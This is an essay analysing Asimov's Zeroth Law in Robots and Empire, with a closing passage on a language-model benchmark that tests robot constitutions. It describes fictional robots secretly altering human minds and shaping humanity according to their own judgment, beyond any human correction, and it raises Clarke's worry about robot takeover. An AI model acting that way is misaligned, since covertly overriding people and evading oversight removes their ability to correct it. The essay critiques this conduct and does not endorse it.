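Vasilia replies that humanity is an abstraction that nobody can point to or see injured. According to Fandom's summary, this abstractness also keeps Daneel from convincing Giskard that the law is valid, but Giskard accepts it "enough" to stop Vasilia and remove her memory of his powers.

It would be strange for a person to base serious action on a principle they only half believed. This is easier to understand in a positronic brain, where the Laws act as potentials that oppose and reinforce each other. If Giskard half accepts the Zeroth Law, it may produce a weak potential in him. This would not overcome the First Law in a direct conflict, but it could settle a case in which the other potentials were nearly balanced.

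The First Law may well have given Giskard nearly equal reasons to alter Vasilia's mind and to leave it alone. Any adjustment might damage her mind, but handing Giskard to an ally of Amadiro would endanger people on Earth. Giskard usually erases memories to spare people the distress of knowing about him, but that reason does not fit Vasilia very well. She is hardly alarmed by his powers, since she gave them to him and wants him back.

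Giskard probably acts on both laws. The First Law gives him a reason to stop Vasilia, but he would have to interfere with her mind to prevent a danger to Earth that is uncertain. The Zeroth Law strengthens his reason to stop her. If the First Law had been enough, he could have stopped her sooner, without Daneel's argument. To act on the Zeroth Law alone, he would have needed to accept it much more fully than he does. Taking away a piece of her knowledge is also fairly mild compared with killing her or ruining her mind, so the scene doesn't show that he could seriously harm a human being for humanity's sake.

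By the end of the confrontation, Daneel has stated the law and evidently accepts it, since he defends it to Vasilia, a hostile roboticist, without freezing. But he does not use it to stop her. Giskard stops her, although he is still unconvinced that the law is valid.

### The attack on Earth

Even with Vasilia's memory erased, the Aurorans still want Giskard. As D. G.'s ship approaches Earth with Gladia and the robots aboard, an Auroran warship intercepts it and demands Giskard, claiming he is broken and capable of harming people. Gladia refuses. D. G. threatens to ram the warship, and it jumps away. Soon after landing, the travelers learn that the warship has sent a smaller vessel down to an unknown part of Earth.

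The Aurorans' claim has some basis. Inaba observes that in Asimov's early fiction, a robot that behaves unexpectedly has basically malfunctioned, often because a human miscalculated. By that standard, a robot that lets another law outweigh the First is broken. According to Inaba, Asimov began writing in the 1970s about robots that could change and grow. Daneel belongs with these later robots, and the novel presents his new law as something he has learned. Still, a human who met a robot with the Zeroth Law might not be very reassured to hear that it had learned the law rather than malfunctioned.

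On Earth, Gladia is speaking to a crowd when a humaniform robot fires a blaster at Giskard. Daneel protects Giskard before he protects a human being.

This order of priorities is difficult to justify under the Three Laws. None of them explicitly requires a robot to protect another robot. Clarke argues that such a duty can follow from the Third Law, because a robot that depends on another must protect it to protect itself. But that duty would rank far below the First Law, so if a robot and a person both needed help, a robot bound by the Three Laws would normally go to the person.

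The Zeroth Law gives Daneel a reason to go to Giskard. Only Giskard can stop Amadiro by altering his mind, so if the blaster destroys Giskard, Earth may be lost as well. Daneel has no time to work through this argument when the shot comes, and must respond immediately, as a robot does when a Law applies. This suggests that the Zeroth Law has become part of how his brain works, whereas in the scene with Vasilia he had shown only that he could state and defend it.

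Alternatively, Daneel may think of Giskard as human. Clarke, citing *Robots and Empire* among his sources, says that two advanced robots come to recognise each other as "human", at least for the purposes of the Laws. In that case Daneel was choosing between two people, and the First Law alone could have made him go to the one the gunman was aiming at. The attack would then be weaker evidence that he can act on the Zeroth Law. But this explanation conflicts with what he and Giskard decided after Solaria, that human beings are members of *Homo sapiens*, and neither robot is one. If Daneel makes an exception for a friend, he is changing the meaning of "human being" to suit himself, which is what worried them about the Solarians.

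When the robots discuss what the choice shows, Giskard still doubts the new law. He objects that it "deals with vague groups and probabilities", whereas the First Law deals with specific individuals and certainties. He still calls it "your Zeroth Law" when he speaks to Daneel. A longer passage in Clarke develops the objection. A robot that must choose quickly already finds it hard to decide which individual may suffer the greater harm. Choosing between an individual and humanity is so difficult that "the very validity of Robotic Laws comes to be suspect". A robot would have to know how humanity behaves, and the Laws of Robotics would begin to merge with the Laws of Humanics, which may not even exist.

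Clarke reports that the robots still agree to implement the Zeroth Law, because they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of dealing with these problems. Giskard can agree that somebody has to protect humanity, and that he and Daneel are best placed to do it, without being sure that he can apply the law correctly. Daneel accepted the law on Aurora and first acted on it when the blaster fired. Giskard had already acted on it against Vasilia, but he didn't fully accept it then and still doesn't when they go looking for Amadiro. Daneel is much surer of the law, but he can't alter anyone's mind, so they have to rely on Giskard.

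## Whether the Zeroth Law follows from the First Law

Daneel tells Vasilia that there is a law greater than the First Law. He says that humanity matters more than one person and then states the law without proving it. The rest of his argument has to come from what he and Giskard learned on Solaria and from what Baley told him. If the Zeroth Law follows from the First, it has applied to Giskard all along and he is wrong to doubt it. Otherwise, he has good reason to hesitate before using it to justify harming anyone.

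### The argument in numbered steps

Put together from these scenes, the argument looks like this:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. (This is the First Law.)
2. Every member of *Homo sapiens* is a human being. (The robots decide this after Solaria.)
3. Individual human beings are parts of a larger whole, humanity. (This is Baley's tapestry.)
4. Humanity as a whole is more important than a single human being. (Daneel says this to Vasilia.)
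5. A robot that must protect each human being must also protect the whole they make up, and if the two duties conflict, the duty to the more important thing wins. (Daneel leaves this unsaid.)
6. Therefore a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm, and the First Law gives way to this rule.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. The conclusion follows if we accept that step, but the step already contains nearly everything in the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the Zeroth Law will doubt step 5 too.

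Deriving the Zeroth Law from the First assumes that a duty to each member of a group brings with it a duty to the group, which isn't always true. Suppose a library tells one librarian to protect every book and another to protect the collection. Much of their work would be the same, such as keeping out the damp, but only the second librarian could sell some dull books to buy better ones.

Step 5 also assumes that a robot owes more protection to whatever is more important. The First Law has never made protection depend on importance. In a line that Clarke quotes from "Evidence", a robot may not harm a human being, "variety skunk or variety angel", and it isn't for the robot to decide whether anyone deserves to die. If a great scientist gets no more protection than a thief, it is hard to see why importance should count when the robot compares a person with humanity.

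There is also a logical difficulty, because if the Zeroth Law followed strictly from the First, a robot that obeyed the First Law would automatically obey the Zeroth too, just as anyone who keeps out of a park also keeps off its grass. The robot would never have to break the First Law to obey the Zeroth, but the amended First Law makes an exception for exactly that situation.

This difficulty disappears when a robot can't keep the First Law whatever it does. The inaction clause makes this fairly common, because a robot often has to choose between injuring one person and letting another come to harm. The robot then needs a way to decide which breach is less bad, and the Zeroth Law might provide one. So Daneel's argument is most likely to work when someone will get hurt either way.

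### Adding up harms

Perhaps Daneel only means that many people matter more than one. If so, the Zeroth Law already follows from the First Law, and a robot can derive it by aggregation, adding up the harms and benefits to different people.

Asimov's earlier fiction gives this reading considerable support. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines that run the world's economy work for humanity's good because of "the overwhelming force of the First Law of Robotics", as quoted by Clarke. Elsewhere, the character who says "we go by numbers" treats head-counting as ordinary practice. In a footnote to *Asimov for Lawmakers*, De Cooman and Petit (2023) mention *Robots and Empire* as suited to discussing the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. They don't argue for the connection, but it is easy to see.

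In an invented case, water is rising around two miners in a tunnel. A robot can reach them in time only by forcing a jammed door, which will break the leg of a third miner lying behind it. The robot breaks the First Law whether it injures the third miner or lets the other two drown, so it compares the harms, and two lives clearly outweigh a broken leg.

The choice is harder if the door will kill the third miner, because a robot generally treats harm it does as worse than harm it allows. Suppose that harm it does counts *k* times as much. The robot should then act only if

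harm prevented > *k* × harm caused.

With two lives against one, the robot should force the door if *k* is less than 2 and leave it shut if *k* is more than 2. Asimov's stories don't agree on a value for *k*. In "The Evitable Conflict", a Machine may not harm anyone "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number". By that standard the robot may break the miner's leg but not kill her. The character who asks about saving "three billion others" seems willing to go further. Clarke points out that the First Law as written doesn't cover a single terrorist who threatens many lives, so the robots have to work out how to handle such cases themselves.

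A robot can use the same method when the harm is only a risk. In a second invented case, a technician is about to open a sealed flask, and a robot can stop him only by killing him. There is one chance in 100,000 that the flask contains a virus that will kill all eight billion people alive. Killing the technician would therefore prevent an average of 80,000 deaths (eight billion divided by 100,000) by causing one. The robot should kill him unless *k* is enormous.

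The technician would very likely die for nothing, and a robot might reasonably object that the First Law mentions harm but not risk. In *The Naked Sun*, a character complains that roboticists have left key words out of the First Law, which really means that a robot may not injure anyone "to its knowledge" or "knowingly allow" harm. A robot that knows of one chance in 100,000 doesn't know that anyone will come to harm. But the robots in "Little Lost Robot" rush to rescue workers from fairly harmless doses of radiation, so they evidently take small risks seriously. If a robot must protect one worker from a small risk, it can apply the same reasoning to each of eight billion people and add up the results, without having to think about humanity as a separate thing.

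Counting heads gives an odd result if another virus would kill everyone except 10,000 people on a remote island. By that measure, this virus would be hardly any better than the one that kills everybody, since 10,000 is a tiny fraction of eight billion. But if humanity is a tapestry, as Baley thought, it would be vastly better, because the islanders could continue the tapestry.

### Protecting something new

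In the last invented case, no one now alive is in danger unless the robot acts. The robot looks after a planet of ten million contented people who live long, healthy lives, have few children and don't want to leave. It predicts that if it leaves them alone, none of them will come to harm, but their descendants will dwindle and die out within 5,000 years. It also predicts that if it wrecks the planet's food supply, 100,000 people will die and the rest will emigrate, and their descendants will settle hundreds of worlds.

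Wrecking the food supply would kill 100,000 of the people now alive, while doing nothing would kill none of them. The value of *k* makes no difference, because acting prevents no harm to any of them. The robot can therefore obey the First Law fully by doing nothing. If the Zeroth Law still requires it to wreck the food supply, the robot has to break one law to keep the other, so that requirement can't follow from the First Law. Giskard's decision about Earth is largely a case of this kind.

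The robot could reply that the future settlers will be human beings too, and that it should count them. Giskard had already counted people who were not yet born when he shut Jander down. But the First Law is about a human being coming to harm, and it is hard to find anyone who comes to harm if the robot does nothing. The settlers will be born only if the robot wrecks the food supply, and people who never exist can't be worse off. The last few people on the old planet may be lonely, but they would never have been born either if the robot had acted. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

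To justify what it does, the robot needs to think of humanity as something that can get better or worse even when nobody now alive becomes better or worse off. Baley's tapestry fits this description because it includes the future and can become more elaborate and beautiful. In another exchange from the novel, quoted in the Goodreads collection, one speaker claims that "changelessness is decay". The other objects that there is no decay without a change for the worse, and the first replies that changelessness *is* a change for the worse. A robot who believed this could say that the contented planet is already harming humanity by not changing, though its people feel perfectly well.

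On this reading, Daneel extends the First Law to humanity as a whole. His wording fits this reading because it closely follows the First Law. Inaba takes much the same view, saying that the Laws are intended for individuals but should also cover the human race. Clarke likewise says that Asimov saw a need to extend the First Law.

But one could extend the First Law to other things as easily as to humanity. In Asimov's Foundation novels, the planet Gaia, which has a collective mind, follows a similar law that it may not harm life or allow life to come to harm. If a robot may replace "a human being" with "humanity", it could arguably use "life" instead, and might then have to protect a forest from the people cutting it down. Daneel has a reason to stop at humanity, because Baley taught him to value the tapestry of human lives, but that reason doesn't come from the First Law.

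Extending a duty also doesn't explain why the new part should outrank the original duty. A babysitter who agrees to look after the neighbours' children as well hasn't agreed to put them first.

People who apply the Zeroth Law to real problems tend to assume both its new object, humanity, and its priority over the First Law. In *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, Hedlund and Persson (2024) reword Asimov's laws as responsibilities for people who develop AI. They consider a developer whose recommender algorithm shows people such different material that they can hardly hold a democratic debate. Hedlund and Persson assume that damage to democracy harms humanity. They conclude that the developer must put the long-term, collective good before the short-term, individual one because the Zeroth Law ranks first, even though an individual user may lose something by getting the same search results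 as everyone else.

Hedlund and Persson's example doesn't really need humanity as a separate object. They themselves call damaging democracy a way of severely harming human beings, and the citizens who lose their democracy are alive now. A robot could add up each citizen's losses and perhaps reach the same answer. So the example is more like the flask than the contented planet.

### A law the robots made

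The robots' behaviour suggests they are doing something more drastic than adding or extending. Robots in other stories compare numbers of people without trouble, so if Daneel were only applying the First Law to more people, he would have no reason to come close to mental freeze-out in the middle of the word "modify". Giskard also says "your Zeroth Law" to Daneel, as though it belonged to him and not to robots in general. As Inaba notes, no human gave the robots this rule, and they take on the tension it creates.

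*Judgement after Automation* (2024) is an article about who or what is capable of determinative and reflective judgement. It interprets several of Asimov's stories using the ideas of the philosophers Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt. In Kant's terms, determinative judgement applies an existing rule to a particular case, while reflective judgement starts with the case and looks for a rule. A robot following the Three Laws mostly needs determinative judgement, though it may find this difficult. Daneel, however, starts with a threat to Earth that his rules don't cover well and looks for a better rule.

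The best evidence against this reading is that robots aren't supposed to be able to change their Laws. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), a blog essay, describes the robots' broken-off sentences as the inner conflict of rational beings with "immutable Laws". If the Laws are immutable, Daneel can only discover what they already contained, which would fit his claim that there *is* a greater law.

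But adding a Law may be easier than removing one. Clarke argues that the stories imply a further rule, which he calls the Meta-Law, that a robot may act only while the Laws govern what it does. A robot that dropped the First Law would break this rule. Daneel keeps all three Laws and puts another above them, so the Laws still govern his actions. This may be why he can finally state the new law without freezing, even though its exception changes the First Law a great deal.

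The most plausible account combines these readings. A robot can deal with most emergencies under the First Law alone by adding up harms. Baley gives Daneel the idea that humanity is something to protect, and Daneel himself decides to rank it above individual humans. He is right that the First Law leaves something out, but he doesn't derive his addition from that law.

### Three earlier versions

Asimov and one of his translators had written similar rules decades before *Robots and Empire*, but the rules differ on who should benefit from the harm.

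Susan Calvin's version, in "The Evitable Conflict", comes closest to Daneel's wording. People are losing their jobs because the Machines have given out improper information, according to COVE's online summary, *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, of tampering with them. Calvin tells him the Machines are causing the disturbances themselves to remove threats, including members of the Society.

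Calvin's argument for her version differs from Daneel's. In the passage in Shmoop, she reasons that because the Machines serve everyone and not "any single human being", the First Law becomes a law about humanity when it applies to them. Her reasoning depends on the Machines running the whole economy, which puts everyone in their care. Daneel and Giskard belong to Gladia, and nobody has put them in charge of humanity. They could not use Calvin's argument without first explaining how humanity came to be in their care.

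The harm is also much smaller in Calvin's case. The Machines put people out of work to protect an economy that everyone now alive depends on. This is like breaking the miner's leg, and aggregation can justify it fairly easily. The case doesn't show that a robot could sacrifice living people for a better future.

In Baley's version, a bitter joke near the end of *The Caves of Steel*, a robot may hurt people if it can prove this is for their own good. The same person suffers the harm and gets the benefit, as when a doctor sets a broken bone, so the robot doesn't have to weigh one person's harm against another's benefit. Clarke calls the line cynical and uses it to show how far a robot's behaviour depends on judgment. A clever enough robot could find a way to prove that almost anything was good for the person it harmed.

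In Jacques Brécard's French translation, *Les Cavernes d'acier* (1956), the harm must ultimately benefit humanity in general but need not benefit the victim. Brécard may have remembered Calvin's line, which had been in print for six years, or he may have taken "the human being" to mean mankind. Either way, his translation put the idea into one of Asimov's novels 29 years before Daneel stated it.

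Brécard's version is looser than the Zeroth Law in one way, because it lets a robot harm someone to benefit humanity, whereas Daneel's law covers only harm to humanity. The difference matters for the contented planet, because Brécard's robot would only need to say that settling hundreds of worlds would be a benefit, while Daneel would have to argue that not settling them would be a harm. Brécard's version is stricter in another way, because his robot must find a way to prove its case, which the Zeroth Law doesn't require.

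### Who decides what the words mean

Clarke objects that the Zeroth Law lets robots define its terms. The word "human" already had several possible meanings, and "humanity" doesn't appear in the original Laws. Asimov has a robot introduce it. Clarke concludes that the robots define both words "to refer to themselves as well as to humans, and ultimately to themselves alone". This would be a robot takeover like those in earlier fiction, except that the robots would not need force. He adds that Asimov doesn't present this as the inevitable result of the Zeroth Law.

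This is not a very convincing description of Daneel and Giskard. The species definition they chose after Solaria, which Clarke himself quotes, excludes them both. His objection best fits the robots in another story he cites, who learn to "disregard shape and form" when judging between human beings. One of them comes to regard his companion as a human "more fit than the others". Daneel and Giskard decide who is human by species, so they don't consider fitness.

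Human beings might not define the words any better, either. Landaree's definition came from the Solarians, human roboticists with every right to design their own robots. If Daneel and Giskard had accepted whatever definition their makers gave them, they might have been safer for some people and much more dangerous for others.

The objection is stronger if it is about who can correct the robots. They chose the species definition to prevent destruction, and if they came to think it would also lead to destruction, the same reasoning would let them change it. No human could object, because nobody would know. Clarke worries elsewhere about a future culture inheriting robots with the values of an earlier one, and he argues that if machines are to have values, people need a way to change those values later. People have no such way to change the values of Daneel and Giskard.

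The species definition may also become harder to use over time. Clarke asks how a robot should classify people with more and more artificial parts, who could be described as either improved humans or biologically improved machines. This would seldom matter in a household, but a robot planning for the next 5,000 years might have to decide whether the descendants of the people it protects are still human beings, and the answer could change which plan it prefers.

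Their decision also settles only who counts as a "human being". It includes Spacers, Settlers and Earthmen, which is enough to resolve the cases of the miners and the flask. It doesn't settle whether "humanity" means the people now alive, everyone who will ever live, or the tapestry itself. On the contented planet, the robot already knows that all ten million people are human, but it still has to choose between them and descendants who may never exist.

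## Whether a robot can measure harm to humanity

When Daneel states the Zeroth Law, Vasilia asks how he would know that he had harmed humanity, without disputing that it matters more than one person. In the passage as Clarke quotes it, she says, "What is your 'humanity' but an abstraction?" and challenges Daneel to point to it. A robot can see and understand an injury to a particular person, and she asks whether Daneel can see or understand an injury to humanity.

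Her objection would stand even if the Zeroth Law followed from the First, or if Fastolfe had built it into Daneel's brain. Daneel would still have to recognise harm to humanity to obey the law. If he couldn't, the exception in the amended First Law would be dangerous, because he could stop protecting any individual whenever he believed humanity was at risk, and nobody could show him that he was wrong.

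### What there is to point to

The strength of the objection depends on whether "humanity" means all individual people, which Clarke calls a collective, or a thing in its own right, which he calls a generality.

If humanity is a collective, Vasilia's challenge is fairly easy to meet. A robot can't point to everyone at once, but it can point to people one by one and see their injuries. In an epidemic, the harm to humanity consists of the harm to the people who fall ill, and a robot could count them.

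If humanity is a generality, the challenge is harder, though not hopeless. The children of a fishing village might start speaking the language of the nearest city. None of them is hurt, and some will earn more than their parents did, but the village language is at risk, as a linguist can show by counting its speakers under twenty. A language is about as abstract as humanity is, yet people broadly agree that it does well when people speak it and badly when they stop. They have no such agreement about humanity, which might do well by growing in number, living longer, settling more worlds or becoming more varied. A Spacer and a Settler would rank these very differently.

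Vasilia is slightly wrong about what Daneel needs. He could measure harm to humanity without being able to point to it, but he would have to say what he was counting, which he hasn't done.

### Certainties and probabilities

Giskard's complaint that the Zeroth Law deals in "vague groups and probabilities" implies that the First Law does not. Clarke thinks this is poetic license on Asimov's part, because harm to individuals has always involved probability too.

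Asimov's other stories bear him out. In one that Clarke describes, a man tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and the two unknowingly poison someone. In another, a robot brushes aside a man's arm during a mock attack and breaks the bone, which it could not have foreseen. Clarke adds his own example of a robot untrained in first aid that moves an accident victim and damages the spinal cord. He also points out that the probabilities in such decisions are mostly not objective, so a robot has to use judgment to estimate them, as a person would.

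Clarke still accepts Giskard's main point, since he thinks probabilities are far harder to estimate for groups than for individuals. One reason, which he doesn't give, is that robots get a lot of practice with individuals. If a robot misjudges how to lift an accident victim, it finds out within minutes, and every other robot can learn from the mistake. After ten thousand accidents, their estimates should be quite good. But there is only one humanity, and a robot that decides on its behalf may wait centuries for the result. Even then it won't know what would have happened if it had decided differently.

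### The hum of a population

The robots eventually answer Vasilia by appealing to telepathy. In a passage that Clarke quotes, they consider an ability to detect "the hum of the mental activity" of everyone on Earth together. If Earth has a hum, one can imagine that the whole Galaxy has one too. The speaker asks, "How, then, is humanity an abstraction?" and concludes that it is something you can point to.

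Clarke is unimpressed, remarking that Asimov's robots will perhaps inevitably become good at "sophistry and polemic" as they learn to reason about abstract concepts. This is a little unfair, because the hum is a direct answer to Vasilia's question of whether Daneel could point to humanity. Someone outside a theatre can't see the audience, but can tell from the noise that there is one, roughly how big it is and whether it is enjoying the play. Giskard could know about Earth's population in much the same way.

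The reply still has weaknesses. The robots only imagine the hum of the Galaxy. Vasilia also can't check the reply, because she can't hear the hum that Giskard hears. Neither can Daneel at this point in the novel, so nobody could correct Giskard if he misheard it.

Identifying something is only a small part of measuring harm to it. A doctor judging how bad a broken leg is needs an object (the leg), a unit (such as weeks without walking) and a baseline (how well the patient would be walking if the leg had not broken). To decide whether to operate, she also needs a forecast of how the leg will heal with and without the operation. A robot would need all four to measure harm to humanity.

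The hum Giskard detects comes only from people who are alive now, while Baley's tapestry also includes the dead and people not yet born. Giskard can therefore detect humanity as a collective, but only its living part. The First Law already protects living people, so the hum helps him identify the part of humanity for which he least needs a Zeroth Law.

To measure harm by the hum, Giskard would have to decide what makes a hum good. If louder is better, humanity gains whenever the population grows, however miserable the extra people are. If happier is better, he could improve the hum by calming everyone down, and the placid humanity of the later novels would presumably rate very well. He would also find no harm on the contented planet from the previous section, because its hum would stay cheerful for thousands of years while very slowly growing fainter.

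Suppose a plague reaches a city of a million people. If a robot does nothing, 100,000 will die. If it seals the city, 20,000 will die, including 5,000 who would otherwise have survived. Sealing the city leaves humanity 20,000 people worse off than the day before the plague, but 80,000 better off than if the robot had done nothing. The robot should clearly use the second baseline, but then it has to compare the real city with a hypothetical one, whose minds telepathy can't detect.

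The inaction clause makes the baseline even harder to choose. Perhaps a cleverer robot would have lost only 10,000 people. If the baseline is the best result anyone could have achieved, the robot that sealed the city has broken the law by allowing 10,000 avoidable deaths, despite saving 80,000 people. By that standard, a robot would almost always be harming humanity, because it could almost always have done better. With a more modest baseline, the robot could say that a missed opportunity is not a harm, but then it might have no duty to help humanity spread to new worlds.

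Giskard can sense how people feel now through the hum, but to obey the Zeroth Law he needs to know what will happen to them later. The answer may depend on how far ahead he looks, and the law doesn't specify how far that should be. A war may look like a disaster after ten years, a blessing after a hundred and a disaster again after a thousand. Clarke mentions a robot in one of Asimov's novellas who learns, after many generations of self-development, that what looks like cruelty to a human being may be kindness "in the long run".

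Giskard could wait to gather more information, but the inaction clause also covers harm that happens while he waits. Clarke calls this danger "paralysis by analysis". A robot has to decide when it knows enough to act and guess how much more it would learn by waiting.

### When a robot can manage without measuring

A robot can sometimes tell that one outcome is worse than another without measuring either. A virus that kills everyone is worse for humanity than no virus, whether one counts people, years of life, happiness or settled worlds, so Daneel wouldn't need a unit to compare the two. Vasilia's objection is weak in such cases, which may be why the Zeroth Law seems so reasonable when people first hear it.

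The trouble starts when preventing a disaster has a price. Say that a robot can reduce the risk of human extinction, but only by a plan that will certainly kill one million people. There are eight billion people alive, so the robot breaks even, counting lives, if the plan reduces the risk by

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

If the plan cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, the robot should go ahead, since this saves 80 million lives on average. If the plan cuts the risk only to 1.99%, it saves 800,000 lives on average, and the robot should not go ahead. To choose correctly, the robot must therefore estimate, to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, the chance of something that has never happened.

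The break-even figure also depends on who counts as humanity. If the robot includes future generations, it is considering something more like Baley's tapestry than the people now alive. If it estimates that 800 billion lives are at stake, it breaks even at 0.000125 percentage points, and the plan that was clearly wrong becomes clearly right, although neither the plan nor the risk has changed. A robot that had not settled what "humanity" means could reach either answer without making an arithmetic error.

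### Why the robots want Laws of Humanics

The robots think more about forecasting than about the other parts of measuring harm, which is why they take up Fastolfe's idea of Laws of Humanics. These would describe how people behave, more like the laws of physics than the Laws of Robotics, which are commands that a robot obeys because roboticists built them into its brain.

The robots worry that the laws of robotics will begin to merge with the laws of human behavior, because a robot can't work out what the Zeroth Law requires until it can predict how people will react. To obey the First Law, a household robot needs to know things like how hot a stove is and how far a child can fall. To obey the Zeroth Law, it also needs to know what a frightened government will do, and whether people who lose their homes will start again somewhere else or fight over what is left.

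On Baleyworld, Giskard discovers that crowds are easier to predict than individuals, which gives the robots some reason to hope that such laws exist. This discovery is the beginning of psychohistory, and it seems to contradict Clarke, who thinks that groups are harder to predict than individuals.

Both of them can be right. Suppose that each of eight billion people has a 1% chance of joining a riot this year, and that everyone decides independently. It is very hard to say whether any particular person will riot. But the expected number of rioters is 80 million, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the real number is likely to stray from the expected one, is

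√(8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 8,900.

So the real number will very probably be within 20,000 of 80 million, an error of less than one part in a thousand. Individual quirks cancel out, and the relative error shrinks as the number of people grows.

However, people don't decide independently whether to riot. If a rumour raises everyone's chance from 1% to 2%, there will be about 80 million extra rioters, and studying a bigger population won't help the robot predict the rumour. A large population averages out individual luck but not causes that affect everybody together, such as plagues, inventions and wars, which are also the events most likely to harm humanity.

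The same difficulty appears in the plot of *Robots and Empire*. Earth is in danger because of Mandamus's idea and Amadiro's grudge. A science of crowds could hardly have predicted either, and Giskard and Daneel have to uncover the two men's plan by ordinary detective work. Giskard himself would be even harder for a psychohistorian to account for, since a single robot who can alter politicians' minds may change what billions of people do.

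A forecast also depends on accurate information. In Asimov's story "The Machine That Won the War", which Clarke summarises, a giant computer receives poor data during a war and doesn't process it reliably, because too few experienced people are available to maintain it. The managers responsible each adjust the results by intuition and hide this from one another. The executive director doesn't know this, but he doesn't trust the machine much and uses his own judgment. Giskard would be harder to fool, since he could sense that the managers were hiding something. But he couldn't question everyone who reports on the state of a planet, let alone a Galaxy.

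Even perfect psychohistory would not give the robots a unit for measuring harm to humanity. It would help with the baseline, because they could predict the future with and without an action and compare the two. But if they had to choose between twenty crowded, peaceful worlds and two hundred thinly settled ones that constantly quarrel, they would know exactly what each choice led to and still not know which was better for humanity.

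### From choosing to shaping

By the end of the novel, the robots want to do more than forecast. They conclude that "it is not sufficient to be able to choose" and that they must be able to shape humanity. Clarke takes the choice to be between different human beings or classes of human being. In this novel, the most important classes are the Spacers and the Settlers.

Giskard has favoured Earth's people for two centuries. The Zeroth Law makes this uncomfortable because the Spacers are human too. If the Settlers do well and the Spacers wither away, part of humanity has come to harm. Neither group is ideal, since the Spacers rely on robots too much and the Settlers may be too attached to Earth. If the robots could change what people are like, they might not have to sacrifice one group to the other, and they could even see this as the gentler policy.

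Shaping human behavior would also make it easier to forecast, just as a gardener can predict the shape of a hedge he cuts much better than that of a wild bush. If the robots never find the Laws of Humanics, they could get some of the same benefit by making people more predictable.

But shaping what people want undermines perhaps the most sensible measure of harm, which is how far people get the kind of life they want. With that measure, the robots could choose between a quiet life on ten worlds and a hard one on a thousand by asking which would suit people better. Once they can shape what people want, though, they can make either future suit people perfectly, and the question no longer helps them choose.

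The robots could reply that something always shapes what people want. The Spacers didn't choose to prefer comfort to exploration. They grew up surrounded by robots who did everything for them, so robots had already shaped their wants, though not on purpose. If Giskard leaves people alone, their parents, governments and machines will go on shaping them, perhaps badly. This is a fair reply, but those influences are numerous, they often pull in opposite directions, and people can notice them and argue back. People can't argue with Giskard's influence because it is secret. If he also made them content with his mistakes, he would lose their discontent, which is the best evidence of those mistakes.

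### Daneel's later admission

In *Robots and Empire*, the robots admit that the Zeroth Law is very hard to apply and that the Laws of Humanics may not exist. But they are only beginning their work. They can answer Vasilia by pointing to the hum of human minds, and they have some hope of finding psychohistory, so they decide to go ahead.

Asimov returned to the question a year later in *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later. Golan Trevize, a politician from the Foundation, goes looking for the lost planet Earth and finds Daneel living inside the Moon. When Daneel tells him about the Zeroth Law, Trevize asks how he decides what injures humanity as a whole. Daneel replies that the law was the answer in theory, but that in practice "we could never decide". He explains that a human being is a concrete object and one can judge an injury to a person, whereas "Humanity is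 an abstraction."

This is Vasilia's objection, down to the word "abstraction", and Daneel now agrees with it. He doesn't mention the hum. When he argues with Vasilia in the earlier novel, though, he has never tried to live by the Zeroth Law and has no reason to think he will fail. Asimov had also had another year to think about the problem when he wrote the later line. That line is good evidence that the problem was never solved in Asimov's fictional history, but not that Daneel and Giskard knew this when they acted.

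It is also hard to take "never decide" quite literally, because Daneel tells Trevize that he has been guiding humanity since Baley's time. He brought about the settlement of a planet of Alpha Centauri, the development of psychohistory and the creation of Gaia, the planet with a collective mind. He made these decisions without being able to measure their effects on humanity. He presumably means that he never found a way to work out the right answer from the law and had to rely on his own judgment.

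Daneel's last plan is to extend Gaia into Galaxia, a single mind that would include the whole Galaxy. This would address Vasilia's objection directly, because humanity would become one being that a robot could point to and that could presumably say when something hurt. But it would also be the most extreme kind of shaping, since the robots would make humanity measurable by turning it into something else.

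Daneel manoeuvres Trevize, a human, into making the final choice, without influencing which way he decides. Trevize chooses Galaxia because advanced life from outside the Galaxy may one day attack, and a united humanity could defend itself better. His reason concerns humanity's survival, where a robot has least need of a unit for measuring harm, but he still has to guess how likely the attack is.

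### Three Laws and Four Laws in a language model

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) compared a language model's judgments under the Three Laws and under the Four Laws, which include the Zeroth. The researchers used a model's memory of 824 works, mostly science fiction, to generate dilemmas for robots and possible answers. Three people judged 264 answers to 51 of the dilemmas and agreed completely on 189. The researchers then gave each set of laws to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and asked it whether each answer broke them. Its verdicts matched the human ones 91.0% of the time with either set. In a harder test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. It then scored 70.9% with the Three Laws and 72.5% with the Four, a difference of about three answers out of 189.

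Adding the Zeroth Law made almost no difference here, but the test doesn't show whether a model can measure harm to humanity. The main results leave out the answers that people disagreed about, where measuring would matter most. Many of the others need no measurement. In one dilemma, based on *The Terminator*, a defence computer is deciding whether to launch a nuclear strike on major cities, and all three people said it shouldn't.

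A third set of instructions in the same study consists of a single rule, to do what is best for humanity, which is roughly the Zeroth Law without the other laws. It also scored 91.0% in the ordinary test, but only 44.4% when the model's idea of good and bad was reversed, which is worse than guessing. Sermanet and colleagues explain that such a general rule leaves much open to interpretation and relies on the model already being well behaved. This is the same difficulty as with the unit, because the rule doesn't specify what is good for humanity and the model has to decide that itself.

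Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues discuss the same rule in a companion paper, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They point out that a robot can try to do what is best for humanity but can't perfectly predict the long-term consequences of its actions. They also warn that a goal such as "maximizing the benefit to humanity" is open to many interpretations, some of which could hurt individuals unnecessarily.

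## Giskard's decision to let Earth become radioactive

Near the end of *Robots and Empire*, Giskard has a few minutes to judge what is best for humanity and no agreed way to measure it. Two men are about to make Earth uninhabitable, and he stops one of them but lets the other continue.

### The nuclear intensifier and its two settings

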